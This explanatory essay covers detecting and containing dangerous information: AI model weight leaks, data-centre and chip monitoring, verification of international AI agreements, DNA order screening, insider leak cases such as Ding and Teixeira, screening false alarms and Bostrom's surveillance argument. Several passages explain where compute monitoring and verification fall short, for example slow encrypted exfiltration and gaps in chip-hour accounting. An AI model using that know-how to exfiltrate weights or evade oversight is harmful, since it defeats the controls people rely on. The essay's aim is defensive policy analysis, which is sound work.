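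A terabyte is a small amount of internet traffic. Streaming films in the highest common quality, at around 7 gigabytes an hour, uses a terabyte in about 140 hours. At busy times the internet exchange in Frankfurt, where networks pass traffic to one another, carries more than 10 terabits per second, so a terabyte goes through in less than a second. Even the re-uploaded copy of WizardLM-2, which Microsoft had withdrawn, would have generated some 2,700 terabytes of traffic in a month if each of its 9,808 downloads fetched the complete file of about 280 gigabytes.

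Training a model leaves a far larger physical trace than releasing its weights. The biggest AI data centre on record in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the capacity of its computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, while the city of San Diego uses 800 megawatts on average. A server that sends out a file might draw 500 watts, about one two-millionth of that capacity. Data centres on this scale take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to reach full power, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

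### Why the trace gives no warning

Almost everything an observer can see comes from making the model, and releasing it adds very little. The same data centre can train one model that stays closed and another that the owner gives away. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can at least measure how enriched the uranium is, which gives some evidence of its likely use. Measuring a data centre's power or cooling can't show whether the owner or an employee will post the weights.

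The release blends into ordinary traffic, especially if the data is sent slowly. A thief who spread a terabyte over 30 days would need only about 3 megabits per second, less than streaming a high-definition film takes. Encryption, which most internet traffic now uses, hides the contents from anyone monitoring the connection. A weapon design or a genome is small enough to send at full speed without standing out.

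Lawful acts also look the same as unlawful ones. A company that runs Kimi K3 on 1,000 servers has to copy the file to each of them, a total of 1,560 terabytes of legitimate transfers. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026. Somebody posting a stolen model could use the same website, the same file format and much the same amount of data. The difference is permission, which leaves no physical trace. Observers of radio dishes have a similar problem, since a message to a star can look like routine traffic.

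Finally, almost no time passes between the decision and the completed act. A country that already has plutonium metal still needs at least a week to make bomb parts, and inspectors can time their visits accordingly. In the month between two visits to a data centre, somebody could send a one-terabyte file more than 3,000 times in a row.

Some companies give notice of a release, as the company behind Kimi K3 did, but a thief or careless employee who leaked a model's weights would not.

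### Finding large training runs

A new leading model must be trained before it can be released, and training is much easier to detect than release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for regulating computing power instead of data, algorithms or finished models: training runs need large installations that use a lot of electricity, governments can restrict who buys advanced chips, and the number of calculations is a rough measure of how capable the model will be.

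Epoch AI finds large data centres by following up company announcements, news reports and building permits, then checking satellite images. It often estimates a site's power from the cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI says about 80% of its estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. It concentrates on sites of roughly 100 megawatts or more because smaller ones are harder to find.

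Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, asked how small a data centre could be before outsiders would miss it. They measured size in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip, and allowed about one kilowatt for each:

| Facility | Power | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
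| 100 H100s | 100 kilowatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, whose image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Four is a small number, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But none of the owners was trying to hide their data centres, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

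Electricity records are of limited help, because many businesses use a lot of power around the clock. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, and some draw as much as 500 megawatts. Ansari adds that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, and found no published study of how often such monitoring raises false alarms. Programs that also use network and chip data have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody tried to fool them in those tests.

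Tracking the chips is more promising than searching for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. An inspector could follow each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Existing chips are harder to track. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

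Governments can use this monitoring to learn which organisations may soon have a powerful model that could be leaked or released. They can then ask about security and release plans before training finishes. The monitoring will miss anyone who steals a model, or who downloads an open one and makes it more dangerous with modest further training.

### What inspectors could verify inside a data centre

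Governments that agreed to limit AI development would want to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method much like nuclear accounting. The owner declares which models it trained, with what data and code. Sensors on the chips measure power use, which gives an estimate of total computing. A secure computer repeats selected pieces of the declared work to check whether the results match. If the declared work accounts for nearly all the computing, too little is left for a secret training run.

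Inspectors could also place devices on the cables between chips or rely on security features built into the chips. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify compliance with rules on large-scale AI in this way, but much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against serious attempts to cheat it. Ansari cites an estimate that security features for metering computation would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

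Baker and colleagues limit their claims to activities that use thousands of chips for months. They accept that a leading model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, which power sensors would probably miss. For example, a data centre with 10,000 chips provides 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. If its records of chip use were uncertain by 2%, a figure invented for illustration, 432,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed, enough to run 25 eight-chip servers the whole time. Copying weights takes almost no chip-hours, so the records could show no discrepancy even if the weights leaked.

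Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, argues that a ban on certain AI research would be hard to check because data centres and chips are the only input with a notable physical footprint, and research needs few of them. About half of the algorithmic improvements behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. AI systems that do research would be even harder to find than human researchers because they are easy to copy.

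Scher lists 28 measures that could support such a ban. Three concern the spread of algorithms, data and AI systems able to do AI research, and Scher classes all three as prevention rather than verification in the usual sense.

The best time to monitor model weights is while they are still in known data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that building closely. Baker and colleagues add that chips with suitable security features might store the weights encrypted, so that only other monitored chips could read them. Neither measure helps once somebody has an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

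Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting how much data can flow into and out of a group of chips. The limit is meant to stop separate groups from joining in one large training run, but it would also slow an upload of model weights. A connection that carried one megabyte per second could deliver well over 100,000 words of written answers each second, but would need more than 11 days to transfer a one-terabyte model. This would give security staff time to notice a leak, unless someone carried the weights out on a drive. The limit would not protect a genome, which would pass through in a few thousandths of a second.

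### Hardware as a lever after release

Someone who has a model's weights still needs chips to run it, much as someone with a bomb design needs plutonium. This is an obstacle for the largest models. In *Kimi K3*, the computer-rental company Vast.ai says a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can run the model, but buying one is too expensive for many teams. A government that controlled the sale and rental of these chips could keep some people from running a model whose weights they already had.

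The control would also limit large-scale use. An eight-chip server of this kind draws roughly 15 kilowatts, so running Kimi K3 on 700 servers would take about 10 megawatts, the level at which satellites become useful. Cloud companies, which rent out most of the chips that small groups can get, could check their customers' identities. But Ansari warns that a customer refused by one company can divide the work among others.

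The comparison with plutonium fails for a single copy running on eight chips. Eight chips are about 0.00004% of the 20.2 million in the world, too small a share for anyone to track for long. Renting one server is also routine. A cloud company that does not look at its customers' data would struggle to distinguish the original model from a copy with its safeguards removed, because both use the same chips in much the same way.

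Running a model also takes fewer computing resources over time. Compression let one of DeepSeek's models run on a desktop computer. Engineers have also reduced the calculation needed. Kimi K3 uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each piece of text it processes, though the computer still has to store them all. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms and chips to keep reducing the hardware that a dangerous ability requires.

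If, for illustration, the number of chips needed for a given ability halved every year, an ability that needs eight chips today would need one in three years. By then it might run on equipment that governments do not track. Controls on hardware can therefore delay misuse of a released model and limit its scale, which may give defenders time to prepare, but they weaken as the model ages. By contrast, a bomb made in 2030 will need about as much plutonium as one made in 1990.

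### DNA orders

Dangerous biological information has a better checkpoint: the purchase of DNA. Anyone can send a gene's sequence as a tiny file, but using it in a laboratory requires actual DNA. Most laboratories order long pieces from specialised companies, which can screen the order and ask who the customer is.

Screening DNA orders works better than watching internet traffic because the manufacturer has to read the sequence to make it. The customer cannot encrypt the order and still receive the right molecule. Making and shipping the DNA usually takes days or weeks, during which the manufacturer can ask questions or refuse. The manufacturer can also stop a dangerous order without evidence of a leak, wherever the customer found the sequence.

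But not every company screens its orders, and benchtop machines that make DNA could let some customers avoid the companies altogether. The Paraphrase Project also showed that AI could disguise dangerous sequences from screening software. A company that sees only part of a sequence may not realise what the whole is for, so companies would have to share information about suspicious orders, without delaying the many legitimate researchers who study the same viruses.

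DNA screening can detect a customer's attempt to order a dangerous sequence, but not the sequence's publication, and an attacker caught by one company might succeed with another. But a published sequence does no harm until somebody makes the DNA and acquires the skill to work with it. Software for attacking computers has no equivalent checkpoint, because its users need only the computers they already own.

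The table compares these acts. The last column lists what warning outsiders could get from physical traces, without an announcement or a tip-off.

| Act | Trace of preparing it | Trace of doing it | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverting plutonium metal to a bomb | Reactors and processing plants that take years to build | A shortfall in the plant's accounts | Years for new plants; 7 to 10 days after a diversion |
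| Training a leading AI model | A new data centre, or a large share of an existing one | Often 100 megawatts or more, for months | Months to years |
| Publishing a model's weights | The training run, which does not reveal the owner's plans | 21 minutes of traffic for Kimi K3 on a 10-gigabit line | None |
| Stealing or leaking the weights | Little or none | The same traffic, or a small drive | None |
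| Running one copy of Kimi K3 | Buying or renting an eight-chip server | About 15 kilowatts | None, unless the supplier checks the customer |
| Publishing a dangerous genetic sequence | Sometimes laboratory work, which looks like other research | A few kilobytes | None |
| Ordering DNA made from that sequence | None beyond an ordinary laboratory | An order that the company has to read | Days to weeks, if the company screens |
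| Sending a message to a star | A radio dish that may already exist | A narrow beam; about 21 kilowatt-hours for the Arecibo message | None |

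## Detection records: how leaks were found and what earlier detection would take

Satellites and power meters cannot detect someone copying a file, but copying usually leaves an entry in a computer log, and the person who did it may talk. Organisations that guard secrets therefore monitor their staff, accounts and networks. Official records of past leaks give some idea of how well this works.

### Linwei Ding at Google

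Google hired the software engineer Linwei Ding in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about the data centres where it trains AI models. He copied that information to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023, according to the Justice Department's announcement of the first charges, *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested*. The material described chips, network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Meanwhile, Ding worked with one Chinese start-up and then founded another.

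Google nearly caught Ding in early December 2023. The Wire China reports from his trial that security staff had noticed 66 files going to his personal account. Some contained information about other employees, so the staff suspected he was about to leave and recruit colleagues. An investigator questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator then closed the case, although Ding had already uploaded more than 14,000 pages.

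He resigned on 26 December. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* says that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks earlier, so the download came after the interview.

An outsider exposed Ding. In November he had presented his company at an investor conference in Beijing, where he boasted in his slides of his work at Google. Google officials learned of the talk three days after he resigned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024). They suspended his access, searched his network history and found the uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly back to Beijing.

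This was 19 months after the first upload and eight months after the last. The evidence had been in Google's logs all along, but each day one of its systems records about 3 trillion data points and another records six million uploads and downloads. A filter that flagged only one transfer in 10,000 would still leave staff with 600 a day to investigate. After the tip, they had to search only one person's records.

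Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the files or opened them after uploading them. The FBI seized his devices and obtained the contents of his accounts. If he was the only outside holder, the FBI came unusually close to recalling the stolen files. But nobody can prove that he made no other copy, and he presumably remembers some of what he worked on.

A jury convicted the former Google engineer on all 14 counts in January 2026. In August the judge threw out the seven counts of economic espionage, finding too little evidence that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, but upheld the seven for theft of trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His sentence was one day less than a year in prison, plus nearly 190,000 dollars in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced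 to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). That penalty may not deter someone who hopes to make a fortune from a start-up.

### The Discord leak

Google's investigators did not know whom to look at until they received a tip with a name. Jack Teixeira's colleagues, by contrast, already had reason to worry about him. Teixeira was a junior airman who looked after computers for an intelligence unit of the Air National Guard in Massachusetts. He shared highly classified documents with a small group on Discord, a chat service popular with video game players. Good Morning America reported that the documents later spread much more widely. FBI agents arrested him in April 2023.

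The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit* says that some members of his unit knew he was seeking out intelligence but failed to take proper action. The investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing documents on. According to the inspector general's full report, three people deliberately withheld information they should have given security officials, and some feared that the officials would overreact. If any of the three had spoken up, the leak might have ended several months earlier.

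The inspector general also criticised the unit's management for inconsistent guidance on reporting security incidents and a lack of supervision on the night shift. People with permission to use a classified system also acted as if they needed to read everything on it. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, including the colonel in charge of the wing, whom it removed from command. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and received 15 years in prison.

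The warning signs look clearer now than they did then. Many people with access to secrets are curious about them, and very few leak. The unit could still have limited Teixeira to the documents his job required, without deciding whether he was a leaker. That would have done him little harm if he was merely curious.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

Intrusions by outsiders are common enough for statistics. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, investigates break-ins for its customers, and Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of this work in 2025. The median intruder went unnoticed for 14 days, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant also recorded who raised the alarm:

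| Cases in 2025 | The victim noticed first | An outsider told the victim | The attacker told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All investigations | 52% | 34% | 14% |
| Ransomware | 41% | 15% | 44% |

Victims noticed intrusions first more often than in 2024, when they did so in 43% of cases. An outsider still raised the alarm in about a third of cases, as with Ding. Those intrusions had lasted a median of 25 days, compared with nine when the victim noticed first.

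Ransomware attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to reveal themselves. Someone who steals a model's weights to use them quietly has no need to, so espionage is a better comparison. Endigest's summary of the report gives an average of 122 days before detection for a category that combines espionage with North Koreans who take remote computing jobs under false identities. Even 14 days is far longer than the 21 minutes it would take to transfer Kimi K3's weights over a fast connection.

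### Leaks that nobody found

All these figures leave out leaks that nobody discovered. Suppose victims found 60 of 100 intrusions. The published median would be roughly the 30th-shortest detection time. If the other 40 lasted longer than any of the 60, the median for all 100 would be roughly the 50th-shortest detection time, which could be much longer. If victims found fewer than half of the intrusions, the median for all of them could not be calculated.

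The people who are caught are also likely to be less careful than any who remain undetected. Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's systems to investors, and Teixeira shared documents with people who could pass them on.

The record also leaves out leaks that were prevented. A manager may move a resentful employee to another project, or an employee may drop a plan after learning that a second person has to approve each download. Neither event produces a court case, and often nobody knows that it prevented a leak. Leaving out these cases makes monitoring look less useful than it is, while leaving out undiscovered leaks makes it look more useful.

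An organisation with two separate ways of finding leaks can estimate how many it misses. Suppose its own monitoring finds 20 leaks and outsiders report 15, including 5 that the monitoring also found. The monitoring has found a third of the leaks that outsiders reported. If it finds a third of all leaks, there were 60 altogether, and 30 remain unknown. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. For leaks, it would probably give too low a total, because blatant leaks are easier for both monitors and outsiders to notice.

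### Why screening raises so many false alarms

Because leakers are rare, monitoring everyone more closely can flag far more innocent people than leakers. In a company with 5,000 staff and one leaker, a test that catches 95% of leakers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will probably catch the leaker, but it will also flag about 50 innocent people. Each person flagged would have less than a 2% chance of being the leaker.

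The test is still useful because it has cut the number of suspects from 5,000 to about 51. If the company gives those people a second test that is just as accurate, and its errors are unrelated to the first test's, anyone who fails both has a 64% chance of being the leaker. Unrelated errors are hard to arrange, because any test based on file transfers may flag an engineer whose job involves moving large files.

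Repeating the test adds to the problem. If the company runs it every month and the errors are random, about 11% of innocent staff, or nearly 570 people, will fail at least once in a year. If the errors are not random, the same 50 people may fail every month and remain under suspicion. How the company treats those who fail matters most. It can discreetly check the access records of 50 people, but if it suspended 50 people to stop one, it would soon have trouble keeping staff.

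The best-known example of this comes from the lie detector, or polygraph, which records a person's heart rate and other bodily responses to questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considered 10,000 imaginary employees, 10 of them spies, and a fairly accurate test. The examiners can choose how suspicious a result has to be before it counts as a fail:

| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
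|---|---|---|---|
| Catch most of the spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Keep false alarms low | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the first setting, about one in 200 people who fail is a spy. With the second, it is about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. Only a more accurate test, not a different threshold, would catch more spies while failing fewer innocent people. The council thought real screening was almost certainly less accurate than tests about a specific incident, and concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for government agencies to rely on to screen staff.

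The council did accept that polygraph tests might deter some people or lead them to confess. Monitoring at an AI company could similarly deter a would-be leaker, even if it never identified one. But the council also warned that managers who trust the test too much may relax their other precautions, and in the imaginary agency, the spies who passed would have official clearance.

### Guarding the places where the information sits

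A company can avoid many false alarms by monitoring only the people with access to the information instead of all its staff. If only 20 of the 5,000 employees can reach a model's weights, a test with a 1% error rate would produce one false alarm every five rounds on average.

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues (2024) set out the standard version of this approach in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report for RAND, an American research organisation. They advise developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and to give fewer people access. The report identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The levels correspond to attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state agencies.

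A simple calculation shows why access matters so much. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1% chance per year of being willing to leak the weights, independently of the others. The table gives the chance that a leak is possible in a given year:

| Rule for access | 200 people with access | 20 people with access |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 18% | 2% |
| Two people must agree | 1.7% | 0.02% |

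Requiring a second person's approval helps about as much as removing 90% of the people with access. Doing both reduces the chance of a leak to roughly 1 in 5,300. The real benefit would be smaller than calculated, because a leaker might recruit a friend or deceive the second person, and a busy colleague may approve requests without reading them. The calculation also leaves out break-ins by outsiders.

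In *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic described more than 100 security controls to protect its model weights, including a rule that two people must authorise access to them. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, as Scher and Thiergart had proposed for data centres under an international agreement.

These measures were Anthropic's protection against criminals and other non-state attackers, so they are little evidence of how secure the weights would be against a determined state. The commentator Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company's 2026 policy also requires protection against insiders. It recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Including the chief executive makes sense, because a chief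 executive who can waive the access rules can let someone who isn't on the approved list release a model.

Logs cannot stop someone from taking a copy, but investigators can use them to find out what was taken and who took it. This is useful even when the copy cannot be recovered, because a developer who knows which model was stolen can warn the people it might be used against. Without that information, the developer knows only that someone broke in and has to guess how serious the breach was.

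Review before publication guards against accidents and rash decisions because a second person reads the paper, or checks the contents of a software update, while it can still be held back. But the review has to be hard to skip. Microsoft already required its safety board to approve new models when its researchers posted WizardLM-2 without the toxicity test. If the upload itself had needed the board's approval, the researchers would have discovered their mistake a few hours earlier.

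Guarding only the weights also leaves much of a company's knowledge unprotected. Ding took technical documents, and the code that Anthropic accidentally published in March 2026 contained no weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the methods that make AI systems better. These methods are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and somebody can give one away in a short conversation. RAND concludes that they are harder to protect than weights, but that companies can still reduce the risk substantially with practical steps. Companies can restrict access to documents, but they have no practical way to limit what engineers remember when they change jobs.

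### Too many places to guard

One company's security protects a secret only while the other holders protect it too. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models. Four have a 2% chance each year of losing control of theirs, and the fifth has an 18% chance, as in the calculation above. The chance that at least one model gets out in a given year is about 24%. If the four careful companies reduce their own risk to 0.02%, the total falls only to 18%. If they instead help the fifth to match their original 2%, it falls below 10%. A company that worries about the spread of such models may therefore reduce the risk more by sharing its security methods with a careless competitor than by improving its own.

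This no longer works when too many people have the material to identify them all. Once Teixeira's documents had spread beyond his Discord group, stricter controls at his base could protect only the documents that had not yet leaked. Independent discovery causes a similar problem. Even if Google had guarded its quantum circuits perfectly, André Schrottenloher would still have worked out similar ones in France.

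### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

If anyone might discover or already have the dangerous information, there is no short list of people to watch. Bostrom takes this problem to its conclusion in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but one day somebody may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is roughly that at some level of technology, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless it has changed how it governs itself.

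Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. If people could make a bomb at home without plutonium or enriched uranium, inspectors would have no nuclear material to count. Even if only one person in ten million wanted to use such a bomb, that would be about 800 people today.

The usual safeguards would not work against this. Police mostly act after a crime, which is too late if one crime can destroy a city, and governments have no reliable way to make every country take part. Bostrom therefore argues that stabilising such a world would require far stronger preventive policing and global governance. For the case where one person can cause a catastrophe, he imagines a device that everyone has to wear. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, a news article about the paper, describes how this "freedom tag" would transmit encrypted audio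 and video, which computers would check for signs of dangerous behaviour. Human officers would review anything suspicious, ask the wearer to explain and send someone to investigate if necessary.

Bostrom estimates that if monitoring one person came to cost about 140 dollars a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of the world's economic output. For 8.2 billion people, the total would be roughly 1.15 trillion dollars a year. Governments could afford this if they believed that the alternative was the end of civilisation, so cost is not the strongest objection to monitoring everyone.

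Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or recommend that anyone build this system now. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a forum essay that criticises the paper, points out that critics often miss how narrow the claim is. Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if certain discoveries are made, such as a biological technology that would let one malicious person kill billions. Otherwise, he treats the possibility of such a discovery as one reason for surveillance. The strength of that reason depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true, and other reasons may outweigh it. He gave the "freedom tag" an Orwellian name to remind readers how people could misuse the system.

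### Error, abuse and entrenched power

Even if the computers wrongly flagged each person only once in ten years, they would raise more than two million false alarms a day. If there were 100 real plots a year, officers would see about eight million false alarms for each one. At 15 minutes per alarm, checking them would take about 70,000 officers a day. That is feasible, but the officers would almost never see a real plot and might stop expecting one.

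Bostrom relies on human review to correct errors. An officer who hears a reasonable explanation can leave the person alone, so most mistakes would cause a few minutes' delay and some embarrassment. This is a fair answer for laboratory work that looks odd on camera. It is less convincing for informational acts, because someone uploading a dangerous file looks just like someone uploading holiday photographs. The officer would need to see the file and understand it in the few minutes before the upload finished.

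The system would also create a new group of insiders. If each of those 70,000 officers had the same 0.1% yearly chance of leaking as the staff in the earlier example, about 70 a year would be willing to leak recordings from people's homes. Nobody could recall those recordings once they were out, either. Officers or their superiors could also use the system to blackmail rivals or follow journalists.

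The gravest objection to universal surveillance is that it could entrench a bad government. People usually remove such a government by talking to one another, organising and keeping some plans secret until they are ready. A government that can listen to every conversation could stop this at the start, and if it ruled the whole world, no foreign country could shelter its opponents. Adopting universal surveillance might then be as irreversible as releasing a dangerous technology.

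Bostrom accepts that surveillance could strengthen despots and enforce conformity, and that global government could become a global tyranny. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before the surveillance system operates, much like the two-person rule for model weights, and showing each official only the information needed for a particular task. He thinks such a system might be both effective and hard to misuse, but leaves open how likely this is in practice. The bodies would have to stay independent for as long as the system existed, and the government they were supposed to restrain might appoint their members.

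The choice depends partly on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the world is vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and that surveillance would halve the resulting danger. Surveillance would then have about a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If it also raised the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than 5 percentage points, and the two outcomes were equally bad, it would do more harm than good. People's guesses about these probabilities are likely to depend on how much they trust their governments.

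Bostrom sees a problem with waiting for clearer evidence before building a worldwide surveillance system, even though waiting avoids an irreversible step. A black ball may give no warning, and the system would take years to build. A government could build it in advance and leave it switched off, but he calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and warns that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch it on.
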